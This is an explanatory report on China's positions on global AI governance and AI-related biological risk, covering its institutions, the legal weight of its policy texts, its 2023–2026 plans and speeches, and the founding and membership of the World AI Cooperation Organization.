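# China's positions on global AI governance and its state-backed work on AI and biological risk

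## Who speaks for China on AI and biological risk?

China and the United States lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and China is also one of the leading powers in biotechnology. Since 2023 the Chinese government has proposed ways to govern AI worldwide, written rules for AI companies at home and joined international talks on the technology's dangers. One of those dangers is that an AI system might help someone make or spread a disease-causing organism or a toxin. China deals with AI and with biological threats through largely different laws, offices and experts, so a "Chinese position" on AI and biological risk can come from the president, a regulator, a diplomat, a university centre or a newspaper. Only some of these sources can commit the government.

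### How AI could add to biological risk

AI could add to biological risk by two routes. One is through general language models, the kind behind chatbots, which are trained on a vast body of text, much of it scientific. Such a model can gather scattered knowledge, explain a paper to someone without the training to read it, and suggest why an experiment failed. The main fear is that more people could attempt what only specialists can attempt today.

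The other route is through biological AI models, which are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. Researchers use them to predict how changing a protein will affect its function, or to propose sequences not found in nature. Their users are mostly trained biologists already, so the worry is more about what a capable team could design than about what a beginner could learn. The two routes can also combine, since a general model can operate a biological one for a user.

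Neither kind of model makes anything physical, so a person still has to obtain materials and equipment, do the work by hand, avoid infection, and test whether the result behaves as the advice or the design predicted. Laboratory skill comes largely from practice, promising designs often fail when tested, and a supplier can refuse a suspicious order. A model's high score on a biology exam is therefore weak evidence that a novice could use it to produce a weapon. Finding out how much good advice helps people overcome the physical obstacles requires experiments with people.

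Such experiments measure what is usually called uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with working from other available sources. A model that reproduces a textbook may give out alarming information and still provide almost no uplift, because the person could find the same information in a library.

Two more terms recur in the Chinese debate. Dual-use research is legitimate science that others could use to cause harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall the parameters once they are released. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, Chinese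 developers promote such models partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them. The report also cites experts' concern that others can modify and redistribute them with little oversight.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, but it has no body to verify that its members comply. China joined in 1984 and has a matching ban in domestic law. Article 61 of its Biosecurity Law forbids anyone to develop, make, acquire, store, possess or use such weapons, or to finance or assist others in acquiring them, according to the official English text in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

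### The authorities

The Communist Party stands above the state in China, and Party commissions sit at the top of the AI hierarchy. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 overview of the system, the policy analyst Sheehan writes that real power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines and Party committees inside state bodies. He also warns that outsiders can see little of the internal politics, and calls parts of his own account informed speculation. Under Xi Jinping, who leads both Party and state, two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest organ, matter most on AI. Cai Qi chairs the commission on cyberspace, and Ding Xuexiang chairs the commission on science and technology.

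The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans, including the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. One level down, the ministries and two bodies that rank slightly above them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), issue almost all the regulations.

Biosecurity has its own chain of command. Under Articles 10 to 12 of the Biosecurity Law, as published by China Daily, the "central leading body for national security" decides strategy and major policy. The Asia Centre for Health Security (Asia CHS) identifies this body as the National Security Commission, which Xi heads. The law also creates a subordinate National Biosecurity Work Coordination Mechanism. This standing committee of ministries and military organs has an office for routine work and a panel of expert advisers.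 The table compares the two systems.

| Body | Work on AI | Place in the biosecurity mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules | Not on the law's list |
| Planning commission (NDRC) | Coordinates AI policy across ministries, without a public mandate; leads the AI+ plan | Not on the list |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial uses, standards, testing; co-signs CAC rules | Not on the list |
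| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Long-range strategy and research funding | Member; also handles biotechnology strategy and guidelines on dual-use research |
| Foreign Ministry | Speaks for China in AI talks | Member |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Intelligence; tests for cyber vulnerabilities | Not on the list, but acts on suspected deliberate attacks |
| Health and agriculture ministries | No leading role | Members; laboratories, human, animal and plant disease |

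The bodies that regulate AI are missing from the right-hand column, but the law may not exclude them. The official English version appears to give a closed list, whereas the machine translation of the amended law in NIAID's *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), on a US government site, has "such as" before the ministries, which leaves room for others. The CAC could sit in the mechanism's meetings without any change to the law. On the AI side, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the institutions behind the planned US-China dialogue, concludes that no Chinese body combines the skill to evaluate the most advanced models with authority over the security, industrial and diplomatic questions they raise. On paper, then, no body in Beijing has clear responsibility for dealing with the misuse of AI for biological harm.

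The Foreign Ministry comes closest to joining the two fields. Its Department of Arms Control handles the BWC and coordinates the ministry's work on AI, and the department's chief holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. His statements abroad are official positions, but they may not lead to action at home, because the ministry, according to Asia Society, lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the military.

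### Which texts carry weight

Political weight and legal force are different things in this system, and a text can have much of one and none of the other. In rough order of authority:

1. A speech by the top leader creates no legal duty but sets the line that officials then follow. Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". No company could break that sentence in court, and any ministry drafting a rule will have it in mind.
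2. A law comes from the National People's Congress, the legislature, or from its Standing Committee, and binds everyone. The Standing Committee passed the Biosecurity Law in October 2020, and the current version, as NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* records, dates from April 2024. AI has no comprehensive law of this kind. Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said on 3 November 2026 that the commission was speeding up work on legislation, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese news report.
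3. A ministry rule also binds, within a narrower field, and most Chinese AI regulation takes this form. Carnegie Endowment (2023) singles out three early examples, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.
4. A technical framework gives expert guidance under a regulator's eye. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the one that matters here. It binds nobody, though Sheehan reports that its list of risks now guides the drafting of technical standards.
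5. A white paper, which the State Council's information office publishes, sets out the government's position at length. It is better evidence than a technical framework of what the leadership wants the world to hear, and worse evidence of what engineers will have to do.
6. A state institute's paper, for instance from Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, gives its authors' views. Draft AI laws by Chinese scholars belong here as well; Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* points out that they have no legal effect, however much they look like bills.
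7. A state newspaper's editorial shows what the Party is content to see in print. It is not a government position.

Foreign coverage can confuse these levels. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, says version 3.0 of the Safety Governance Framework "mandates broad content and data controls" and contrasts it with the European Union's AI Act. But the Framework is guidance, unlike the AI Act, which is a statute. The newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, called the first version "not a new hard law", and the official announcement of the second presented it as a technical document of a standards committee. The word "mandates" would lead readers to think that Chinese developers are legally required to follow the Framework's recommendations on biological weapons, but any such duty would have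 to come from another text.

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a text on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines "require" developers to improve their ability to detect and stop improper behaviour. Trivium China, a research firm, called the same text "high-level opinions" that prepare the ground for regulation. Such opinions fall between a rule and a framework because they set out what the ministries expect of officials and companies, usually without penalties of their own.

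Rank also helps when several people or outlets comment at once, as in mid-September 2026. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article in the CAC's own magazine that listed six risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first was the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), a translator's summary, adds that the ministry also warned of the use of AI to create weapons. Around the same time, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained that "threat narratives" were making cooperation on AI harder, and *Global Times*, a Party-run tabloid, attacked the head of the American AI company Anthropic for an "unrealistic delusion" about containing China. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China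 calls them ‘fearmongering’* treats these as competing messages from Beijing, but only Chen's and Guo's statements are official positions, and a government can both warn of dangers to the Chinese state and object to American rhetoric.

### One word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, the prevention of accidents, and security, the prevention of attack or misuse. Translators have to choose between the two, and either choice can mislead readers. "AI safety" suggests a concern with systems that malfunction or escape control. But the CAC spent most of the past five years on what it calls "content security", also *anquan*, which in practice meant keeping AI-generated text within China's limits on political speech. An English text full of "AI security" can sound like a matter for police and spies when the original also covers accidents. Sheehan avoids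 the choice by writing "Safety/Security" in the name of the standards committee's working group on AI.

The choice of words can also obscure which institution is meant. JURIST's *New China biosafety law seeks to prevent infectious disease spread* (2020) refers to the Party's top national security body, which Xi heads, as a "central national safety leadership agency", a name that suggests an inspectorate.

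*Shengwu anquan*, literally "biological *anquan*", has the same ambiguity. In English, biosafety means preventing the accidental release of dangerous organisms, and biosecurity means preventing their theft or deliberate misuse. China's official translators chose "Biosecurity Law", while JURIST and the machine translation on the US site use "biosafety". The Convention on Biological Diversity's *生物安全信息交换所的运作和活动* (2024), a decision under a United Nations treaty on genetically modified organisms, begins its title with the four characters for *shengwu anquan*, and the English version is titled *Operation and activities of the Biosafety Clearing-House* (2024). Beijing University of Chemical Technology's notice *Third Workshop on Global Governance and International Cooperation on Biosafety* (2024) has "Biosafety" in its headline and "Biosecurity" in the name of the same event a few lines below.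 *China's biosafety/biosecurity governance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses both words, separated by a slash.

The Chinese legal concept is wider than either "biosafety" or "biosecurity", so both English translations lose some of its meaning. The law's opening articles, in China Daily's *Order of the President of the People's Republic of China* (2020), apply it to epidemics, biotechnology research, pathogen laboratories, human genetic resources, invasive species, drug-resistant microbes, bioterrorism and biological weapons. Article 2 also counts the "stable and sound development" of biotechnology as part of biosecurity, so a programme to build up the industry can qualify. The World Health Organization's definition of laboratory biosecurity is narrower, covering little beyond the loss, theft, misuse, diversion or intentional release of pathogens and toxins.

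This matters most when a Chinese official offers cooperation on "biosecurity". American listeners may think of terrorists and weapons, while the speaker may have disease surveillance in mind. The Asia CHS review, which a fellow based in China compiled from published literature, ranks emerging infections as a high concern in China and deliberate misuse as only a low to moderate one. That ranking is one author's reading of the literature, not the government's position, but it is a reason to check whether a Chinese statement mentions "weapons", "terrorism" or "misuse" before assuming that *shengwu anquan* refers to them.

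## What does China propose for governing AI worldwide?

China wants states to govern AI through the United Nations, with an equal right for every state to develop AI and no political barriers to trade in it. It also wants AI to stay under human control and out of the hands of terrorists. The government has set out these proposals since 2021 in non-binding position papers, plans and speeches. Most of the programme is about access to AI, and a few sentences cover misuse. Neither the 13-point Action Plan of 2025 nor Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 mentions biological weapons.

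### From weapons to a general programme

China started with military AI. In December 2021 Li Song, its ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted a position paper to a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021) reports that it was China's first paper on the subject. The most specific demand in the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) is that weapon systems stay under human control and that states try to ensure people can suspend them at any time. China also asked the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and to limit the spread of military AI, but it did not propose to ban any weapon. *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building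 autonomous weapons* (The Next Web, 2021) criticizes this omission, and the position paper's wording supports the criticism because it treats states "developing advanced weapon systems" as normal.

In the closing paragraph, China objected to "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked for "man-made barriers" in science and technology to be removed. Almost every text since has included some version of that complaint.

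In November 2022 China presented another paper, on the ethics of AI in general, to the members of the same treaty (Wang, 2022, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*). The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) urged governments to bear in mind "worst-case scenarios", set up early warning, evaluate AI products before use and require developers to avoid the premature use of technologies with serious consequences. These measures would suit a model with dangerous biological knowledge, although the paper named more ordinary harms, such as biased data and lost privacy. It also opposed the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", weeks after the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

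In October 2023, China moved from papers on single subjects to a general programme with its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Initiative claimed that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, called for open-source release and a testing system based on levels of risk, and supported UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. It listed "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups" among the groups of concern. The Initiative is still the reference text, and in November 2025 the Chinese government sent it to a UN commission as the *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

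Under both the Chinese and English versions, anyone who supplies AI products abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text adds that suppliers should accept the host country's legal jurisdiction, which would make it harder for a Chinese developer to argue that a foreign regulator had no authority over it.

The part of the Initiative about helping poorer countries went furthest at the UN. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, initiated by China, on international cooperation in AI capacity building, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, reports that the resolution was adopted by consensus and that China has since held workshops to carry it out. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The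 consensus means that no government, including that of the United States, objected strongly enough to force a vote on the resolution, but it is not evidence that governments accepted the rest of the Initiative.

### Safety in the 2025 Action Plan

The World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, published the next text on 26 July 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points, and most of them concern the spread of AI: data centres, data sets, industrial uses, open-source communities, energy, training. Point 10 is the one on safety. A government that followed it would do roughly this:

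1. Assess the risks of AI in good time and propose measures against each.
2. Sort AI systems by category and level of risk, so that the riskier ones get closer supervision.
3. Build a system for testing and evaluating AI.
4. Share information about risks and threats with other countries, and prepare for emergencies.
5. Make AI services traceable, in order to prevent misuse.

Point 10 also includes data protection, more spending on safety research and open platforms for sharing good practice. Elsewhere, the Action Plan proposes that governments regularly check the safety of AI in public services and that leading AI countries build platforms for the "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that one country could accept another's test results.

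The only reference to biology is the word "biodiversity", in the point on energy and the environment. Health care is mentioned twice, both times as a field in which to use more AI. The text contains nothing on pathogens, toxins, laboratories or weapons of any kind. Unlike the 2023 text, it doesn't mention terrorists, and it includes preventing "misuse and abuse" as a purpose with no indication of who might misuse what.

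Point 10 is broad enough to cover tests for biological risk, along with almost any other test. The document sets no level of dangerous ability at which a developer must stop, assigns nobody to do the testing and specifies no consequence for a model that fails. A government could carry out every item by checking chatbots for leaked personal data and banned political content, without asking them anything about viruses.

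Traceability, the only item aimed directly at misuse, also has a technical limit. It works when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company can record who asked what. It works much less well when users download an open-weight model and run it themselves, and point 5 of the same plan promotes open source. Point 5 does include safety guidelines for open-source communities, and it limits the "open flow" of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. The plan does not say what counts as sensitive, but a biological AI model trained on data about dangerous viruses would be an obvious candidate.

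### The white paper and the Shanghai conference of 2026

On 17 June 2026, China's State Council Information Office published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper about world order as a whole. It calls AI and outer space "new frontiers", and Wang reports in *The white paper making China's case for new rules* that Beijing wants the UN to keep a "central" role in governing both. The white paper added less on safety than on economics. MLex's *China white paper stresses AI cooperation, trade in global governance* (2026) says the government linked AI governance to stable supply chains and developing countries' access to technology.

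The white paper's opening chapter mentions AI and biological threats in the same sentence but does not connect them. In Xinhua's Spanish translation, *Libro Blanco sobre Gobernanza Global del Gobierno Chino* (2026), the sentence presents the misuse of AI as a security risk, then lists biosecurity among the rising "non-traditional" threats, alongside terrorism and cyberattacks.

Xi gave the most authoritative statement of the programme a month later, when he opened the 2026 World AI Conference. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) made four "observations", on innovation, security, culture and global governance. On security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's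 *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this is Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. But she doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do, since "controllability" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary" risks. Arcesati tentatively reads inherent risks as those that come from flaws in a model's design. Secondary risks would then come from how people use the model, presumably including help with a biological weapon. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, thinks the phrase's prominence marks a modest change in attitude. Officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as someone else's problem while Chinese models lagged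 behind, but they no longer can now that Chinese developers are approaching the frontier.

The conference produced a more specific text than the speech. In the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the Chinese hosts asked the world's leading AI companies to develop their models "with prudence" and equip them with "necessary guardrails". They again mentioned terrorists and called for crisis management "on a global scale". The threats they linked to frontier models were to computer networks in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and biology was again missing. A chair's statement is the host's own summary and commits none of the delegations that attended.

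The planning commission (the NDRC) and other departments issued their AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan on the same day as the speech. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight initiatives: data, computing power, open source, applications, training, standards, safety governance and "the common good". According to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026), the safety initiative calls for open platforms on which countries can exchange best practices and cooperate on safety governance. The last sentence of point 10 in the 2025 plan is nearly identical, so the commission seems to have added little on safety in a year. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the new plan a to-do list for WAICO, the intergovernmental AI organisation that China launched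 at the conference.

### Six recurring claims

The same six ideas recur in these texts. The table gives typical wording for each idea, taken from the 2023 Initiative unless marked otherwise, and what a state would have to do to put it into practice.

| Claim | Wording | What it would commit a state to do |
|---|---|---|
| A leading role for the UN | "take the U.N. as the main channel" (2025) | Bring proposals for worldwide rules to UN bodies, and stop settling them in smaller groups |
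| Equal rights | "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" | Stop making access to AI depend on another country's political system or alliances |
| Development alongside safety | "put equal emphasis on development and security" | Count the lost benefits whenever it restricts AI |
| Open source | "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms" | Encourage developers to publish their models, and not forbid it without good reason |
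| No technological barriers | opposition to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | Lift export controls and sanctions that hold back another country's AI industry |
| Human control | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | Make developers build systems that people can review, monitor and trace |

China's commitment to the UN is less firm than the table suggests. China called the UN the "main channel" in 2025, but in 2026 Xi spoke only of recognising its "important role". The white paper repeatedly says that China does not want to replace the present order. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, quotes the paper's idiom about not setting up "a new kitchen". A month after the paper, China set up WAICO, which operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global. Beijing presents the new body as a complement to the UN, and it may turn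 out to be one. China also wants UN decisions to be made by consensus, which would let any single state, including China or the United States, block a rule on dangerous models. The Chinese texts do not discuss this consequence.

China's calls for equal rights and its opposition to barriers cause more trouble for biological safety. Export controls exist partly to keep dangerous technology from people and governments who might misuse it, and a state that limited exports of a biological design tool for that reason would be creating a barrier. China recognised the underlying problem in a 2021 paper that opposed barriers but also asked states to limit the "proliferation risks" of military AI. It has never explained how to tell a legitimate control from an illegitimate one. Xi objected to "overstretching" national security, which implies that governments may invoke it to some extent, but he left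 each government to judge how far.

China's wording on open source has grown more careful. Its call for open source was unqualified in 2023, but by 2025 the wording was "secure, reliable open-source platforms". The World AI Conference's 2026 statement calls on countries to encourage open source "in a responsible manner" and to respect companies' choices. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's collection, gives two reasons why Chinese companies may stop releasing their best models openly: training costs so much that they need paying customers, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. She reads Xi's speech as a sign that Beijing is not ready to give up open source yet. Arcesati mentions media reports of coming restrictions on access to Chinese open models. If Beijing did impose them, it would face the same question it has put to Washington about whether the purpose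 was safety or advantage.

Of China's proposals, human control of AI has the broadest appeal, but it has little to do with biological misuse. A chatbot that explains to a terrorist how to handle a pathogen is under human control, because it is following a human's instructions. Reducing that danger takes different measures, such as testing a model's knowledge, having it refuse some requests and checking who has access. These measures would fall under misuse in the Chinese texts, which discuss it in a sentence or two at a time.

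"Equal emphasis" on development and security affects decisions only when the two conflict. If a test showed that an open-weight model useful to vaccine researchers was also useful to an attacker, a regulator could not tell from the Initiative or the Action Plan whether to allow its release.

### Influence, export controls and risk

Critics say that the programme is meant to extend Chinese influence and weaken export controls, and that reducing risk is a much lower priority. A rough count supports the claim about priorities. Safety is the main subject of one of the Action Plan's 13 points, one of the commission's eight initiatives and one of Xi's four observations, and Xi ended that observation with his complaint about national security. All the promises that include figures are about development. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training and seminar programmes over five years,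 and offered 30 countries the use of MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system. He gave no figure for testing models or for helping other countries to test them.

The claim about export controls has weaker support. China was already complaining about barriers in December 2021, ten months before the American chip restrictions, although Washington had by then imposed other limits on Chinese technology companies. The complaint is also milder in some texts, such as the 2025 Action Plan, which mentions reducing "technology barriers" but not coercion or monopolies. A programme meant mainly to fight export controls would hardly have left those two complaints out of its most detailed text of that year.

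China's critics and its officials largely agree on what China is doing but describe it differently. Schaefer describes WAICO as a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese technology, and the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on it. Chinese officials would call this sharing. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, presents the speech as a challenge to American dominance. If China is buying influence, it is not spending much. Xi's 5,000 places are 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) finds a similar mixture of global ambition and financial restraint in the white paper.

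The Chinese reply is that development should come first. Liu Dian of Fudan University, in *A new paradigm* (2025), praises the Action Plan for moving global governance from a "technology-centric" to a "development-centric" approach that gives priority to narrowing the digital divide. On this view, exclusion from AI is one of the technology's great harms, and a Western agenda that starts from the dangers of advanced models neglects most of humanity. A Chinese institute quoted in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* argues that the United States is the country trying to lock in its dominance, through export controls and rules it writes with a few G7 allies and the European Union, whereas anyone can download Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek without political conditions.

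That is a fair answer to the accusation of bad faith, but it does not answer the criticism about priorities, which Liu in effect concedes. Whether the programme reduces risk depends on the risk in question. More training and cheaper models might well reduce inequality between countries. But they would do nothing to stop someone from using a model to make a weapon, and the spread of capable open models could make that easier.

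Leaders of developing countries who support the programme mostly talk about access. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's report. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a regional office of WAICO. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, raised misuse, but he meant online scams and human trafficking, which are serious problems on his country's borders. According to Fudan University, Cameroon's telecommunications minister, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said that global governance must not marginalise developing countries, and Sri Lanka's deputy minister for the digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, called for mechanisms to narrow the gap between North and South.

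These guests were speaking at their host's event and through Chinese media, so they were unlikely to be heard voicing doubts. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) merges the visiting leaders' speeches into one paragraph of agreement with Xi. Still, their reasons for agreeing are plausible without any Chinese pressure. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, observes that an offer of protection against exclusion from the AI economy matters to any country without a leading AI laboratory, which is most of the world. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, praised China's open-source models at the same event and also asked for common standards on testing models and identifying risks, so people can support wider access and still care about safety.

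### Too general to bind

The other main criticism is that China's principles are too vague to hold anyone to. On safety this is correct. Point 10 of the Action Plan uses verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "advocate", and includes no deadlines, thresholds, inspectors or penalties. Some of the duties are circular. Under the Chinese government's ethics paper, for example, governments should prohibit uses of AI that violate laws, regulations, ethics and standards, which they would presumably do anyway. No outsider could show that a state had broken such a commitment, so no state needs to fear making it. Aid pledges are easier to check, because in 2031 anyone will be able to ask whether China provided the 5,000 places.

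Chinese commentators answer that the principles were only the beginning. *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary hosted by Tsinghua University's international security centre, treats the 2023 Initiative as a "normative foundation" for the practical steps that followed. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* refers in its title to principles becoming "more concrete action". A Fudan University report says global governance entered a stage of institutions, training and projects after the 2025 conference. Another defence of the general wording is that the Initiative itself called for "a gradual approach" and respect for differences in national policy, and a text with strict limits would have attracted fewer supporters.

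These commentators can point to training programmes, a new organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai, and plans that now come from ministries with budgets. But these are steps in development and institution-building, and the wording on risk has hardly become more exact in the same period. China's clearest safety demand on other states may still be its 2021 demand that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time.

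General statements by China's leaders can still affect what happens inside the country. Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. If she is right, the sentences about monitoring and malicious use will matter more to Chinese developers than to foreign governments. The regulators who write the tests would decide whether to include biology.

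## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China initiated and will host in Shanghai. It is based on a treaty, while the rest of China's global AI programme consists of plans, papers and speeches. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and 38 states had signed by November. Its main work is to train people and spread AI to developing countries. Official summaries of the agreement also include a promise of safe AI, but they do not mention testing models, reporting incidents or biological weapons.

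### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Fudan University's CGAIG, reports that Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju, South Korea. Vladimir Putin backed the proposal in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026).

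Even so, no country had formally announced before the day of the ceremony that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Some governments were still finishing their paperwork. Kazakhstan kept its documents open for public comment until 15 July, the Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz reports, and its deputy prime minister signed the next day.

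Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) also lists deputy prime ministers from Laos and Pakistan among the signatories, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres among the guests. Xi announced the new body at the conference on 17 July, as the state news agency Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

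Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their embassies in Beijing, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University CGAIG, 2026). On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the total at 38 and called them all founding members, according to the business outlet Yicai (2026), but he did not name the 38th.

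### Who belongs

The table uses the list of 37 members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. SESEC counts Russia as an Asian country.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
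| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No member of the European Union or the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) is on the list. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* notes that India did not join either. India's absence weakens any claim to speak for developing countries as a whole, since it is the most populous of them. Singapore and Thailand are also missing, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

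Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) and CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) both describe all 29 original founders as Global South countries. The label fits Senegal better than it fits Russia, Belarus or Serbia. Members also have different aims. Kazakhstan says it wants to gain access to good practice and narrow its technological gap. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian products and expertise in foreign markets.

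SESEC reports a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China has about 1.4 billion of those people, and most of the land is in Russia, China and Brazil. SESEC also says that most members have limited technological capabilities.

### What the agreement provides

Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the agreement, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru, and SESEC cites a copy on the website Digital Watch. According to SESEC's summary, the fullest of the secondary accounts, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may become a member, and the Council can grant observer status to states that have not joined and to other intergovernmental organisations. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups.

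SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage them to build open-source software together. The third is to support the UN, partly by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

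Neither SESEC nor China's Foreign Ministry explains how the Council votes, who pays for the organisation or how many states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Only the treaty text is a reliable source on these points. The voting and funding rules will largely determine how much control China has. If each member has one vote and a majority is enough, the other members can outvote China. If the Council needs consensus, any member can block a decision, whether China or a small state such as Lesotho. Voluntary funding would give the largest donors more influence, and China is the most likely large donor.

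Accounts differ in how strongly they describe WAICO's role in technical standards. According to the Russian government's list, as reported by Interfax, the organisation will raise the "consistency" of technical standards and promote interoperability, meaning that different countries' systems can work together. RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, uses stronger wording in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), which lists "harmonizing" standards and "ensuring" interoperability among WAICO's functions. Zakon.kz's summary refers to common approaches to governance, standardisation and safe development. All three describe coordination, and none says that the Council can impose a standard on a member.

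It may not need that power. Suppose a ministry sends its engineers to China for training, finds a Chinese supplier through WAICO and runs its public services on a Chinese model. It will probably adopt the file formats, documentation and safety tests that come with the model, because replacing them would take money and expertise it lacks. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". This could improve or weaken safety, depending on how thorough the Chinese tests are.

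### Outside the UN system

WAICO is outside the UN system, Caixin Global reported. China's Foreign Ministry calls it an "independent" organisation that "follows the purposes of the UN Charter", but an organisation can commit to those purposes without being a UN agency, as NATO does in its founding treaty.

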